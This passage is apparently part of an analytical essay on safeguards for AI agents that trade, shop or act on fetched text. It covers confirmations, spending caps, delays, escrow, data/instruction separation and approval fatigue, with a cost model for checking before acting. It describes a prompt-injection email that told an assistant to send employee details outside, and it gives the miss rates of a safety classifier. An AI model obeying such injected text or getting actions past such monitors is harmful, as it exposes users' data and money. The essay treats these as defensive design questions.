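Cancelling trades can harm people who relied on them. Someone who bought United at $3 might have sold at $8 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, that person would owe shares they no longer had. Exchanges therefore cancel trades only in extreme cases. ABC7 New York reports that the CBOE Stock Exchange reversed a single United trade at one cent, while Nasdaq's trades stood.

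None of these controls checks whether a headline is true. An order to sell 100 United shares at the market price would have passed every limit. The controls also apply to each order or share separately, but many AI agents could read the same false report and sell at once. The Bank of England has warned that agents acting identically could amplify market swings, and it is researching "kill switches" for them, according to OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026).

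### Confirmations, caps and delays for AI agents

Developers of AI agents use similar controls. OpenAI requires ChatGPT's agent to get the user's confirmation before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. Anthropic is stricter with its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, and bars it from purchases and financial transactions whatever permissions the user has given. Asking for confirmation delays the action until the user responds, which may take seconds if they are at a desk or hours overnight. The request would help most if it showed the facts that might have changed, such as the current price and when the agent last checked it.

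Robinhood (2026) relies more on spending caps. An agent can trade only with money that the customer has put in a separate account, and it shops with a virtual card that has its own limit. Customers can choose to approve every card purchase. A cap takes almost no time to check, and it works even when the customer is asleep. It limits the loss but doesn't prevent a wrong purchase, and Robinhood warns that agents may act on "incomplete or outdated information". Customers bear the risk of their agents' trades.

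A general cap also can't enforce instructions for a particular task. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. If the agent orders one anyway, the retailer may accept the order because the user gave the agent permission to shop weeks earlier. Luitel proposes that the user approve limits for each task. The agent's provider would sign these limits digitally, and the retailer would verify them at checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates records of what a user approved, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong.

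The system can also delay an action so that the user has time to cancel it. Gmail can hold a sent email for up to 30 seconds. A delay helps only if somebody looks at the action or new information arrives before the delay ends. A five-minute delay would have been just long enough for AP's denial to arrive in 2013, but United's denial took 23 minutes to reach Bloomberg after the first summary. An agent that waited 23 minutes before every trade would often miss its target price.

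Payments for services can wait longer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes a proposal by researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and elsewhere for a third party to hold an agent's fee in escrow until someone has verified the work. Escrow suits a report or a slide deck, but it doesn't protect money that an agent needs for currency trading, because the agent has to use the money before anyone can judge the result. For those tasks, the researchers propose that the provider put up collateral or an insurer agree to repay losses.

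### Fetched text as data

An agent that reads live pages may also encounter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page, email or file. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that posed as a routine message about restructuring and told the reader's AI assistant to send an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked half of the time in testing. OpenAI says that filters often miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. It therefore also limits what a deceived agent can do. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the system either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

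The general principle is to treat fetched text as data and take instructions only from the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains one way to enforce this in a coding agent. One program scans fetched text and warns the agent if the text looks like an attempt to take control of it. Before the agent does anything risky, a classifier decides whether to allow it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the fetched text, so a malicious page can't directly influence its decision. If a page persuades the agent to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier can block the action because the user never asked for it.

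To save time, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about actions it has flagged. The quick stage alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

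Keeping data apart from instructions doesn't protect an agent from false data. The United article contained no commands, so an agent that ignored every instruction on the page could still have sold the shares. Anthropic's classifier couldn't have caught the mistake either, because it would not have seen the article, and the sale looks authorised if a user has told the agent to sell on news of a bankruptcy. An agent therefore needs to check the facts behind an action separately, for example with the date, account and source checks that were missing in the market cases.

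### Approval fatigue

Confirmations lose their value if people approve them without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which the system would never run.

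Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its product could work with fewer interruptions. But the gap is so large that these two factors would need to have a very large effect to reverse the result. Anthropic has made the classifier the default for most individual and team users, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

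Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must have been about style or preference rather than danger. Still, a travel agent that asks once about the complete itinerary and its total price will probably get more attention than one that asks about every click. Caps can cover the small steps, so the user sees a request only when it matters.

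### The threshold when harm is immediate

If an action does all its harm at once, acting first costs the full *pH* in the earlier loss model, because a later review prevents nothing. Checking first costs

(1 − *p*)*Bf* + *p*(1 − *c*)*H*.

Here *f* is the share of a good action's value lost during the check, and *c* is again the catch rate. As with a hold on software packages, checking first is worthwhile when

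*pcH* > (1 − *p*)*Bf*.

With the earlier figures (*H* = 20*B* and *f* = 75%), the threshold falls from 4.8% to 3.6% with perfect reviewers. If they catch only 60% of errors, it rises to 5.9%.

The catch rate now affects the choice because a review prevents harm only if it happens before the system acts. The review's only benefit is preventing harm from the errors it catches, so poor reviewers provide less benefit even though the delay does just as much damage.

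The operator can also decide not to act, which loses (1 − *p*)*B* in value. This is better than acting unchecked once more than 4.8% of actions are wrong, so an operator whose reviewers catch only 60% of errors should stop acting before the error rate reaches 5.9%. Checking first can be the best of the three options only if the share of errors that reviewers catch, *c*, is greater than the share of value lost by waiting, *f*.

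A quick check can meet this condition even if it misses a lot. The table assumes that value halves every two hours, as before, and applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment to a one-minute check:

| Check | Value lost by waiting | Errors caught | Error rates at which checking first is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours, perfect reviewers | 75% | 100% | Above 3.6% |
| Four hours, imperfect reviewers | 75% | 60% | None |
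| One minute, people approving requests | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| One minute, classifier | 0.6% | 89% | 0.03% to 31% |

Below each range, the operator should let the agent act unchecked, and above it, the agent should not act at all. The ranges leave out false alarms and depend heavily on how much harm an error can do. If one error does 10,000 times as much harm as a good action does good, asking people for approval is no longer enough once more than about one proposed action in 8,700 is wrong. A spending cap reduces *H*. With a $1,000 limit on each transfer, an agent like Lobstar Wilde could still misread its balance, but one mistaken payment could lose at most $1,000 instead of $250,000.
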